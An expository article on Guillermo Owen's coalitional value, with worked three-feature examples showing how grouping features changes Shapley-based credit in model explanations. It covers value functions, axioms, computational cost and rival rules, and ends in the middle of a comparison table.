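# The Owen value: sharing credit among players in fixed groups, and its use in explaining models by groups of features

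## Games, marginal contributions and features as players

The Owen value is a rule for dividing what a set of players achieve together when the players already belong to groups. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1977. It extends the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for players without groups. Owen's rule first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members.

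Both rules belong to cooperative game theory, the study of what sets of players can earn by acting together. Machine-learning researchers use them to explain predictive models, treating the model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, as the players and its prediction as the total to be shared. Owen assumed a coalition structure, which is a division of all players into non-overlapping groups, fixed before anyone shares out credit. People who explain a model rarely have such a division, so they group the features by meaning or look for groups in the data or the model. It is unclear whether these groups can serve as a structure fixed in advance, and the answer depends largely on the underlying game.

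### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a finite set N of players and a value function v. A coalition is any set S of players treated as present together, and v(S) is its worth. The empty coalition has worth 0. When player i joins S, the worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is i's marginal contribution to S.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives a three-player game as an example. Player 1 alone earns 1. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing alone but 2 as a pair. Player 1 does not affect what the other two earn, so {1, 2} and {1, 3} are worth 1 each and all three players together are worth 3. Player 2's marginal contribution depends on the coalition it joins, and is 2 if the coalition contains player 3 and 0 if it does not.

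Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with its marginal contribution on arrival, and average over all possible orders.

| Arrival order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

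Whichever of players 2 and 3 comes second collects the whole 2, and over six orders this evens out to 1 each.

Many orders share the same marginal contribution, because only the set of players already present matters and not the sequence in which they came. Collecting equal terms gives the usual formula for n players:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the weight comes from counting orders. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, and the other players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, out of n! orders in all. For three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. Player 2 in the game above therefore gets 1/3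 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, as in the table.

The formula requires the worth of every coalition, and n players form 2ⁿ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact calculation for an arbitrary model at about twenty features, which form more than a million coalitions. With more features, analysts usually draw arrival orders at random and average each feature's marginal contributions over the sample.

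Shapley justified the rule by four axioms.

- Efficiency: the players' credits add up to v(N), the worth of all players together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: a player's credit in the sum of two games is the sum of its credits in each.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four for every game. The proof uses the fact that any value function is a sum of simple pieces in exactly one way. Each piece belongs to one set T of players and is worth a fixed amount c when every member of T is present, and 0 otherwise. Within a piece, players outside T are null and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable and must split c equally. By additivity, each player's credit in the whole game is the sum of their credits in the pieces. When T has two or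 more members, its piece is the interaction of those players, also known as their Harsanyi dividend. Sivill and Flach's game has two pieces, a 1 that belongs to player 1 and an interaction of 2 between players 2 and 3. The Shapley value always splits an interaction equally among its players, whatever they are.

### From a prediction to a game

In a game that explains a model f's prediction for one input x, the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known, minus a baseline, usually the model's average prediction. With this baseline, v(N), the value when all features are known, is the prediction for x minus the average prediction. By efficiency, the Shapley values sum to this difference.

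Changing the baseline can change how much credit each feature gets, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two features, f = X1 × X2, at the input (1, 1). Measured against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, since the product stays at 0 unless both features change. Measured against (1, 0), X2 gets 1 and X1 gets nothing, because X1 already has the same value in the baseline.

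A model cannot run on part of an input, so to compute v(S) the analyst has to fill in the absent features, commonly in one of two ways. A marginal value function draws them from the data without regard to the values of the present features, while a conditional value function draws them from their distribution given those values. The two agree when the features are independent and generally disagree otherwise. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanation.

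An example adapted from Sivill and Flach shows the difference. The model f = X1 + X3 takes three inputs but ignores the second, X2, which is a copy of X3. Every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X1 is independent of the other two. The prediction for the input (1, 1, 1) is 2 and the average prediction is 1, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide among the features.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
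|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1, X2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X1, X3 | 1 | 1 |
| X2, X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The columns part ways where X2 is known and X3 is not. Under the marginal function X3 is still a coin toss, so knowing X2 changes nothing. Under the conditional function X2 = 1 means that X3 = 1, and the expected output rises by 1/2. The Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 come out as 1/2, 0 and 1/2 in the marginal game and as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the conditional one. (Sivill and Flach state that X2 and X3 would each get more than X1 under the conditional function. With these probabilities each gets half as much.)

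So the conditional function gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. This does not breach the null player axiom because, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the axiom applies to v, not f. The model does not use X2, but X2 is not a null player in the conditional game because it is worth 1/2 on its own. An unused feature can receive credit without being a full copy of a used one. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out a linear model with two standardised features and finds that the unused feature's credit is proportional to their correlation ρ.

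Janzing and colleagues regard this as a reason to use the marginal function. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure one input's effect is to set it by hand while the others vary as they normally do. The marginal function does this. Rozenfeld agrees, and shows that for two features the conditional credits are the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first, neither of which has to be true.

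The marginal function, however, runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as X2 = 1 with X3 = 0 in the example, or, in Rozenfeld's illustration, a driver's licence held by someone under 16. A sum of two features still gives sensible answers for such inputs, but a complicated model has not been trained on them, and its output may mean little. The purpose of the explanation also matters. If X2 causes X3 in the world, someone deciding what to change would want to know about X2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that neither function is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. This seems the most reasonable position, although the case for the marginal function is stronger when the question is only what the model itself computes.

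The choice between the conditional and marginal games also matters for grouping features, because dependence between features in the data can affect v under the conditional function in ways it does not under the marginal one. In the conditional game, X2 and X3 overlap, since each is worth 1/2 alone and the pair is still worth only 1/2. The marginal game of this model does not reflect their connection.

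### The dispute over the value function

Another criticism applies to both value functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023; revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, 2024) argued in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can rank features with no bearing on a prediction above features that matter to it. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) attributed the problem to v rather than to Shapley's formula. They keep the formula but use a v that equals 1 when the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 when they do not. An Owen value computed from the original v would have the same problem.

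*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the smallest example. A model has two features with values 0 or 1. If X1 = 1, the output is 1, whatever X2 is. If X1 = 0, the output is −1/2 when X2 = 0 and 3/2 when X2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), X1 alone determines the output. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. Learning X1 first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so X1's two marginal contributions cancel and its Shapley value is 0. X2 gets 1/4. Under the proposed replacement for v, X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 0.

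The features in this example are independent, so the marginal and conditional functions give the same result. Grouping makes no difference either, because there are only two players. It is less clear whether the scores are wrong. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it gives credit to a feature that appears in no minimal set of features guaranteeing the prediction, or gives none to a feature that does appear in one. These scores are misleading by that standard. But learning that X2 = 1 moves the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and a person who asked how the prediction came to differ from the average might want to know that. The example shows that the usual v is a poor guide to which features guarantee a prediction, but not that it measures the expected output wrongly. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, instead consider the axioms'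 relevance to feature attribution debatable.

### Orders that separate a group

Even with an agreed v, the Shapley value suits many data sets poorly because it averages over every arrival order with equal weight. Suppose that four of a model's twenty features are readings from one sensor, which always reports all four or none. Those four arrive one after another in only one of every 285 orders. In all the others, at least one unrelated feature arrives when only part of the sensor's report is present, so its marginal contribution is measured in a situation that never occurs. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Dimensions of Power* that someone who knows that players tend to form certain groups should not treat all coalitions as equally likely.

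In Sivill and Flach's game the separation doesn't change the credits, because player 1 adds 1 no matter who is present. It matters when an outsider interacts with the group. Suppose a game has value 1 when player 1 is present with at least one of players 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise, and that players 2 and 3 form a group. Player 1 adds 1 in every order except the two in which it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 4/6, or 2/3, and players 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. In two of the four orders where it adds 1, player 1 arrives between 2 and 3. The Owen value excludes these two because it averages only over orders that keep every group together. Player 1 adds 1 in two of the four orders that remain, so its Owen value is 1/2.

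## The Owen value worked out on a three-feature model

Owen (1977), in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, modified the Shapley value for games in which some players are more likely than others to act together "because of personal or political affinities". He called each group in the coalition structure a union. His rule can be defined in three equivalent ways: by applying the Shapley value twice, by a single formula, or by averaging over certain arrival orders. A three-feature model is enough to work through all three.

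The model is f = 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3, and the prediction to explain is f(1, 1, 1) = 11. An absent feature takes the value 0, so the worth of a coalition is the model's output when the features in the coalition equal 1 and the others equal 0.

| Coalition | Worth v |
|---|---|
| {1} | 3 |
| {2} | 0 |
| {3} | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 5 |
| {2, 3} | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 11 |

Feature 1 contributes 3 by itself and feature 3 contributes 2. The remaining 6 comes from an interaction of all three features. The Shapley value splits this 6 equally, so features 1, 2 and 3 get credits of 5, 2 and 4, and feature 1 ranks first. Now suppose features 1 and 2 form a union and feature 3 forms its own.

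### Sharing between unions, then within them

Owen's procedure begins with the quotient game, in which each union acts as a single player. The value of a set of unions is the value v assigns to all their members together. In the example, {1, 2} is worth 3 alone, {3} is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 11. Union {1, 2} adds 3 if it arrives first and 11 − 2 = 9 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value in the quotient game is the average, 6. Union {3} adds 2 if it arrives first and 11 − 3 = 8 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 5.

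Features 1 and 2 now have 6 to divide. Applying the Shapley value to v restricted to their union, with worths 3, 0 and 3, accounts for only half of this, giving 3 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. The Aumann–Drèze value, a 1974 rule that Casajus and Kohl (2013) contrast with Owen's in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, applies the Shapley value within each union in this way. It suits unions that work separately and have only their own earnings to share. Here it gives credits of 3, 0 and 2, which total 6 less than the prediction. Doubling the credits inside {1, 2} would make them add up to the union's 6 but would still give feature 2 nothing, even though removing it lowers the model's output from 11 to 5.

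In Owen's inner game, by contrast, a subset T of a union is worth the Shapley value T would earn in the quotient game if it replaced its union, with the union's other members absent and the other unions unchanged. Giménez and Puente call this altered game a "pseudoquotient game" in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*. The calculation for {1, 2} is as follows.

| Subset T | T adds before {3} arrives | T adds after {3} arrives | Worth in the inner game |
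|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| {2} | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 6 |

The inner worths are 3, 0 and 6, compared with 3, 0 and 3 for the restriction of v. The Shapley value of the inner worths gives feature 1 a share of 4.5, the average of the 3 it adds if it comes first and the 6 it adds if it comes second. Feature 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 1.5. Feature 3 is alone in its union and receives the union's full 5. The Owen value is therefore (4.5, 1.5, 5). Feature 3 now ranks above feature 1, although the model, the input and the value function have not changed.

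Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe the procedure as bargaining at two levels. Members of a union argue over their shares by pointing to what they could obtain from the other unions without their partners. They may deal with another union only as a whole. Features do not bargain, but the inner worths can still be interpreted. The worth of {1} is the average of what knowing X1 adds to the output when X3 is unknown and when X3 is known, with X2 unknown in both cases. Restricting v to the union would leave out the case in which X3 is known, and therefore the interaction of 6.

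In the inner game, the Owen value splits the union whose credit is being divided and keeps every other union whole. It therefore still uses unrealistic coalitions when a union's features always occur together. Suppose X1 and X2 came from a sensor that reports both values or neither. Feature 3's credit would depend only on realistic coalitions, because both sensor values would be present or both missing whenever feature 3 was added. But feature 2's credit of 1.5 depends on v({1, 3}), the output when only one of the two sensor values is present.

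### One formula and four arrival orders

The two steps combine into one formula. For a player i in a union B with b members, in a game with m unions,

Owᵢ(v) = Σ_R Σ_T [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |T|! (b − |T| − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) ]

Here R runs over all sets of unions that leave out B, and Q is the set of all players in the unions in R. T runs over all subsets of B that leave out i. The two weights are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the m unions and one for the b members of B.

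This agrees with the two-step definition. Let w(T) be the worth of T in the inner game. It is a weighted sum, over all R, of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q), which is what T adds to the unions already present. When i joins T, the v(Q) terms cancel in the difference w(T ∪ {i}) − w(T), leaving v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T) for each R, as in the formula.

In the example m = 2, and for features 1 and 2 b = 2, so every weight is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

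- Feature 1 adds 3 to the empty coalition, 3 to {2}, 3 to {3} and 9 to {2, 3}. Its Owen value is 18/4 = 4.5.
- Feature 2 adds 0 to the empty coalition, 0 to {1}, 0 to {3} and 6 to {1, 3}. Its Owen value is 6/4 = 1.5.
- Feature 3 is alone in its union, so b = 1 and each weight is 1/2. It adds 2 to the empty coalition and 8 to {1, 2}, and its Owen value is 10/2 = 5.

For feature 1, these are the same four marginal contributions that enter its Shapley value, but Shapley's formula gives them weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, while Owen's gives each a weight of 1/4. For feature 3, Owen's formula leaves out two marginal contributions, the 2 that the feature adds to {1} and the 2 that it adds to {2}, because those coalitions contain only part of a union.

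The weights can also be read as probabilities. Suppose the unions arrive in random order, and the members of each union arrive in random order with no outsider between them. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the unions in R arrive before B, and the second is the probability that exactly the members in T arrive before i. The Owen value is therefore player i's average marginal contribution over all orders that keep each union together, which is how Casajus and Kohl define it. There are m! orders of the unions and b! orders inside a union of b members, so the number of permitted orders is m! times the product of b! over all unions. In the example, this gives 2! × 2! × 1! = 4 of the six possible orders.

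| Arrival order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | no |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Average of all six (Shapley) | 5 | 2 | 4 | |
| Average of the four permitted (Owen) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 | |

In every row, the interaction of 6 goes to the feature that arrives last. Feature 3 arrives last in two of the six orders. It arrives in the middle in both forbidden orders, so removing them leaves it last in two of four. Its chance of receiving the 6 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds one point to its average credit.

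### How the Owen value divides an interaction

The same reasoning gives a rule for any interaction. Take a set T of players whose interaction is worth c, so that c appears at the moment the last member of T arrives. Suppose that T has members in u different unions. Each of those unions is equally likely to be the last of them to arrive, so each collects c with probability 1/u. Within the union that comes last, each member of T is equally likely to be the last one in. A player who belongs to T, and whose union contains k members of T including that player, therefore receives

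c / (u × k).

For an interaction worth c among the players in T, the Owen value splits c equally among the unions with members in T, then splits each union's share equally among those members. The Shapley value would give each member of T c divided by the size of T. Any v is a sum of interactions and single-player worths, so a player's Owen value is its own worth plus its shares of the interactions. He, Shan and Zhou (2025) write the Owen value in this form in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*.

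In the example, the interaction of 6 involves two unions, so feature 3 gets 3 of it and features 1 and 2 get 1.5 each. Adding the 3 that feature 1 contributes alone and the 2 that feature 3 contributes alone gives (4.5, 1.5, 5) again. For a model that is just the product X1X2X3, explained at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the Owen value is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

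Giménez and Puente work through a larger case with the unions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. An interaction worth 1 among players 1, 2, 4 and 6 involves all three unions, so each union gets 1/3. Players 1 and 2 split their union's third and get 1/6 each, while players 4 and 6 get 1/3 each. If the interaction also requires player 5, player 4 has to split its third with player 5, and the other shares don't change. Under the Shapley value, adding player 5 would reduce the shares of players 1, 2, 4 and 6 from 1/4 to 1/5 each.

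**Interactions of at most two features.** Under both the Owen and Shapley values, a worth that belongs to one player goes to that player. For two players in the same union, u = 1 and k = 2, and for two players in different unions, u = 2 and k = 1. Either way, each player gets half, as under the Shapley value. So if no interaction in v involves more than two features, the Owen value equals the Shapley value however the features are grouped.

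The two rules also agree on a larger interaction T if it has the same number of members in every union it touches, because u × k is then the size of T. For example, both give 1/4 to each feature in an interaction of four features split evenly between two unions. The grouping changes the shares only when the interaction is split unevenly across unions, such as two features in one and one in another.

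Under the marginal value function, a linear model has no interactions, and an ensemble of decision trees that each make at most two successive splits has none beyond pairs. Each feature's Owen value in these models therefore equals its Shapley value, however the features are grouped.

The corollary concerns interactions in v, however, and a conditional value function can create interactions that the model does not contain. Consider a model that returns X3, where X1 and X2 are exact copies of X3 and all three equal 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1, 1), knowing any one feature raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and knowing more adds nothing, so every non-empty coalition is worth 1/2. Writing this v as a sum of pieces gives 1/2 for each single feature, −1/2 for each pair, and 1/2 for all three together. The Shapley value is 1/6 for each feature. With unions {1, 2} and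 {3}, the Owen value is (1/8, 1/8, 1/4). Under the marginal function, the Shapley and Owen values are both (0, 0, 1/2). Groups can therefore change the explanation of a model without interactions when its features depend on one another and the value function accounts for that dependence.

In the product X1X2X3, features 1 and 2 together receive 2/3 from the Shapley value but only 1/2 from the Owen value, because Owen's rule treats all unions alike whatever their size. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure*, trace this observation to John Harsanyi. It is known as the Harsanyi paradox or join-bargaining paradox, since players do better bargaining separately than joining forces when the total exists only if everyone takes part.

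A union can also gain. The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* contain a game in which single players are worth nothing, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are worth 90, 80 and 70, and all three players are worth 120. Its Shapley value is (45, 40, 35). When players 1 and 2 form a union, the Owen value is (55, 50, 15), so both members gain at the expense of player 3. The pairs add up to 240, so the three-way interaction is 120 − 240 = −120, and player 3 bears half of this penalty. In feature explanations, grouping two features therefore lowers their combined credit when their three-way interaction with an outside feature is positive and raises it when the interaction is negative, as it often is when features carry overlapping information.

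Players with identical roles in v can receive very different Owen values for this reason. Giménez and Puente compute the Owen value of a vote among seven players in which players 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Players 2 and 3 share a union with player 5, and player 4 is alone. The Owen value gives 5/36 each to players 2 and 3 and 1/3 to player 4, more than twice as much. A data scientist who puts two of three equally useful features in one group and leaves the third outside should expect a similar gap, which is not evidence that the model relies more on the third feature.

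### Different groupings of the same features

The Owen value always equals the Shapley value under two coalition structures. In the first, every player is a union of one, so the quotient game is the original game and each union's share goes to its only player. In the second, all players form one grand union, so the quotient game has a single player. When a subset T replaces this union, there are no other unions and T earns v(T), so the inner game is v itself and its Shapley value is the ordinary one. The arrival orders give the same answer. Outsiders cannot arrive between the members of a union that has only one member or includes everyone, so all n! orders remain.

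The five possible groupings of the example's three features compare as follows.

| Coalition structure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Feature 2 gets twice as much credit when it stands alone against {1, 3} as when it shares a union with either of the others. Feature 1 ranks first under all but one of the structures. If the groups come from an algorithm, an error in the grouping carries over into the credits, and it can't be detected from the credits themselves because they add up to 11 in every row.

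The last three rows average to (5, 2, 4), the Shapley value. This illustrates a theorem that Casajus published in 2008 and that Casajus and Kohl include in their lecture. If a rule that treats all players alike picks the coalition structure at random, the expected Owen value is the Shapley value. The Shapley value can therefore be read as the credit a player can expect before anyone knows which players belong together. Knowing the groups justifies departing from it, while choosing a grouping for convenience gives less reason to do so.

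### The quotient game property

The Owen values of a union's members always add up to what the union earns in the quotient game. This is called the quotient game property. In the example, features 1 and 2 get 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, which is what {1, 2} earned in the quotient game with {3}. The Shapley value does not have this property in general, and here it gives the two features 5 + 2 = 7.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the proof takes two lines from the two-step definition. The Shapley value is efficient, so the members' credits in the inner game sum to the inner worth of the whole union B. The inner worth of any subset of B is what that subset would earn in the quotient game if it replaced B, so the inner worth of B is what B itself earns in the quotient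 game.

Casajus and Kohl prove the property by counting orders instead. In a permitted order the members of B arrive consecutively, so their marginal contributions add up to the worth after the last member arrives minus the worth before the first arrives. This difference is B's marginal contribution in the quotient game. Each order of the unions corresponds to the same number of permitted orders of the players, because the members of each union can arrive in any order within it. Averaging over the permitted orders therefore weights all orders of the unions equally, which gives B's Shapley value in the quotient game.

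An analyst who needs only the group totals can therefore compute only the quotient game, and can split the totals within groups later without changing them. When v has no interactions beyond pairs, the Owen and Shapley values agree for every feature, so summing the ordinary Shapley values within each group gives the same totals.

Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, uses the property to explain why two populations differ in an average outcome. The populations may have different characteristics, or the same characteristics may lead to different outcomes. Koh fits one predictive model to each population and treats the change from population B to population A as a game. One player, M, replaces B's model with A's. Each of the other players replaces one characteristic of B with its counterpart from A. A coalition's worth is the change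 in the average prediction after its players make their replacements. The coalition structure puts M in one union and all the characteristics in another, C.

The quotient game gives M a credit of ½[v(M) + v(N) − v(C)] and C a credit of ½[v(C) + v(N) − v(M)]. With feature 3 in place of M, these formulas give the credits of 5 and 6 in the worked example. Koh illustrates the method with the difference in average body mass index between British and American men aged 30 to 70, where the inner game divides C's credit among genera of gut microbes.

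Replacing only some of the characteristics produces imaginary people with some values from each population. The two data sets do not determine how those values go together, so Koh has to assume which members of the two populations to pair. Under the Owen value, this assumption affects only the split among the characteristics, because M always arrives when either all or none of them have changed. The Shapley value would also average M's contribution over the mixed cases, so the totals for M and C could depend on the pairing. Koh did not have to search the data for the unions, because they come from the question of how much is due to the model and how much to the characteristics.

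### How many marginal contributions the calculation needs

The formula has one term for each choice of R and T. A player in a union of b members, among m unions, therefore has

2^(m − 1) × 2^(b − 1)

marginal contributions to average, while the Shapley value requires 2^(n − 1). With 12 features in four unions of three, that is 8 × 4 = 32 marginal contributions per feature instead of 2,048.

Many of these involve the same coalitions. The Owen values of all 12 features need the worths of only 208 different coalitions, while the Shapley values need all 4,096. Of the 208, 16 consist of whole unions, counting the empty coalition, and 192 contain some but not all members of exactly one union. Each worth may require running the model on hundreds of filled-in inputs, so the number of coalitions usually determines whether an exact calculation is practical. According to Miroshnikov and colleagues,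 the computation for one feature grows in proportion to 2^(m + b), compared with 2ⁿ without groups.

Both the number of unions and their size appear in the exponent, so the saving is greatest when neither is large. With a hundred features in ten unions of ten, the Owen value requires 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, marginal contributions per feature, compared with 2⁹⁹ for the exact Shapley value. That is a lot of computation but possible with a fast model. Splitting the unions into nested groups lowers the number further. Unions of very unequal size save much less. If 11 of 12 features form one union and the remaining feature stands alone, the lone feature requires only two marginal contributions, but each of the other 11 still requires 2,048, the same as for the Shapley value.

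## Axioms of the Owen value and other ways to divide credit within groups

Owen derived his rule from five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom come from Shapley, and two new axioms replace Shapley's symmetry axiom.

- Symmetry within unions: two members of the same union who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Symmetry between unions: two unions that add the same amount to every set of other unions get the same total.

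Only the Owen value satisfies all five axioms for every game and every coalition structure. As in Shapley's proof, additivity reduces the problem to a single interaction, worth c, among the players in a set T. The u unions with members in T are interchangeable, so by efficiency they split c equally. Within each of these unions, the k members of T are also interchangeable and split the union's share equally, which gives the interaction rule c / (u × k).

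Under the Owen value, interchangeable players in different unions need not get equal credit. In X1X2X3 with unions {1, 2} and {3}, for example, feature 1 can get 1/4 while feature 3 gets 1/2. No efficient rule could satisfy both Shapley's symmetry axiom and symmetry between unions here, since the first requires 1/3 for each feature and the second requires 1/2 for each union.

The Shapley value can give a nonzero total to a union that contributes nothing as a whole. *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2010) gives an example with unions {1, 2} and {3}. Coalitions without player 3 are worth 0, {1, 3} is worth 4, and {3}, {2, 3} and all three players together are worth 3. The union {1, 2} adds nothing, whether it arrives before or after player 3. The Shapley values of its members are 1/6 and −1/3, which sum to −1/6. Their Owen values are 1/4 and −1/4, which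 sum to 0.

### Characterisations without additivity

Additivity is convenient for explaining models. If a model sums the outputs of many decision trees, an analyst can compute the Owen values for each tree and add them up. Additivity is harder to defend as a principle of fair division. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, call it a beautiful mathematical statement that "does not express any fairness property". They replace additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, which requires a player's credit to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Owen value is still the only value that satisfies marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry axioms.

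In the worked model 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3, for instance, feature 2 makes the same marginal contributions as it would in 6X1X2X3 alone, so marginality requires the same credit in both. In the simpler model, efficiency and the symmetry axioms fix that credit at 1.5. The general proof extends this argument by induction on the number of separate pieces in v. A player missing from some piece keeps the same marginal contributions when that piece is removed, which leaves a simpler game whose credits are already known. The symmetry axioms then determine how the players who belong to every piece share what is left.

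He and colleagues instead weaken symmetry between unions. They call two players mutually dependent when neither adds anything to a coalition that lacks the other. Two unions are highly mutually dependent when every player in one is mutually dependent with every player in the other. In X1X2X3 the unions {1, 2} and {3} meet this condition, but in the worked model they do not, because feature 1 adds 3 even without feature 3. The weaker axiom requires equal totals only for highly mutually dependent unions, so it must be combined with other axioms. He and colleagues prove three theorems, each with a different supplement.

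**Invariance across games.** The first theorem keeps Owen's other four axioms and adds a condition on pairs of games. Suppose two games have the same v(N) and the same null unions, and in both games the remaining unions add nothing without one another. Then a union's members must get the same credits in both games if the same members of that union are null in both and its other members add nothing without one another. For example, feature 3 must get the same credit in X1X3 as in X1X2X3, even though the second product requires one more member of the other union. The Shapley value violates this condition because it gives feature 3 a credit of 1/2 in the first model and 1/3 in the second.

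**Super inter-unions marginality** requires that a player's credit depend only on its marginal contributions to coalitions made up of whole outside unions and any part of its own union. The theorem's other axioms are efficiency, symmetry within unions and the weaker union axiom. Of the three theorems, this one is the most relevant to feature groups, because the axiom rules out any influence from coalitions that contain only part of an outside group, such as one of two sensor readings that always arrive together.

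**Conditions on differences.** The third theorem uses efficiency, the null player out axiom (removing a null player changes nobody else's credit), and two conditions on the difference between games v and w. If two members of a union are mutually dependent in v − w, their credits must change by the same amount between the two games. If two unions are highly mutually dependent in v − w, their total credits must also change by the same amount.

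*The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited* (Alonso-Meijide, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2015) gives another characterisation, based on what happens when unions change. Among rules that agree with the Shapley value when every player is alone, only the Owen value satisfies efficiency, balanced contributions within unions, and neutrality. Balanced contributions within unions requires that, for any two members of a union, each one's credit changes by the same amount when the other leaves to stand alone. In the worked model, features 1 and 2 get 4.5 and 1.5 in a union. If either leaves, all three features stand alone and the two get 5 and 2, so each gains 0.5. Neutrality requires that merging two members of a union into a single player leaves the credits of everyone outside the union unchanged. Feature 3 gets 5 whether features 1 and 2 form a union or are combined into one feature.

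### Rules that divide the same groups differently

Several other rules divide credit using the same game and unions. The table compares the credits they give to features 1, 2 and 3 in three models, each explained at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros, with unions {1, 2} and {3}.

| Rule | 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3 | X1X3 | X1X2X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5, 2, 4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
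| Owen | 4.5, 1.5, 5 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Aumann–Drèze | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Kamijo's two-step Shapley | 4.5, 1.5, 5 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Shapley-solidarity | 3.75, 2.25, 5 | 3/8, 1/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Levy–McLean, weighted by size | 5, 2, 4 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

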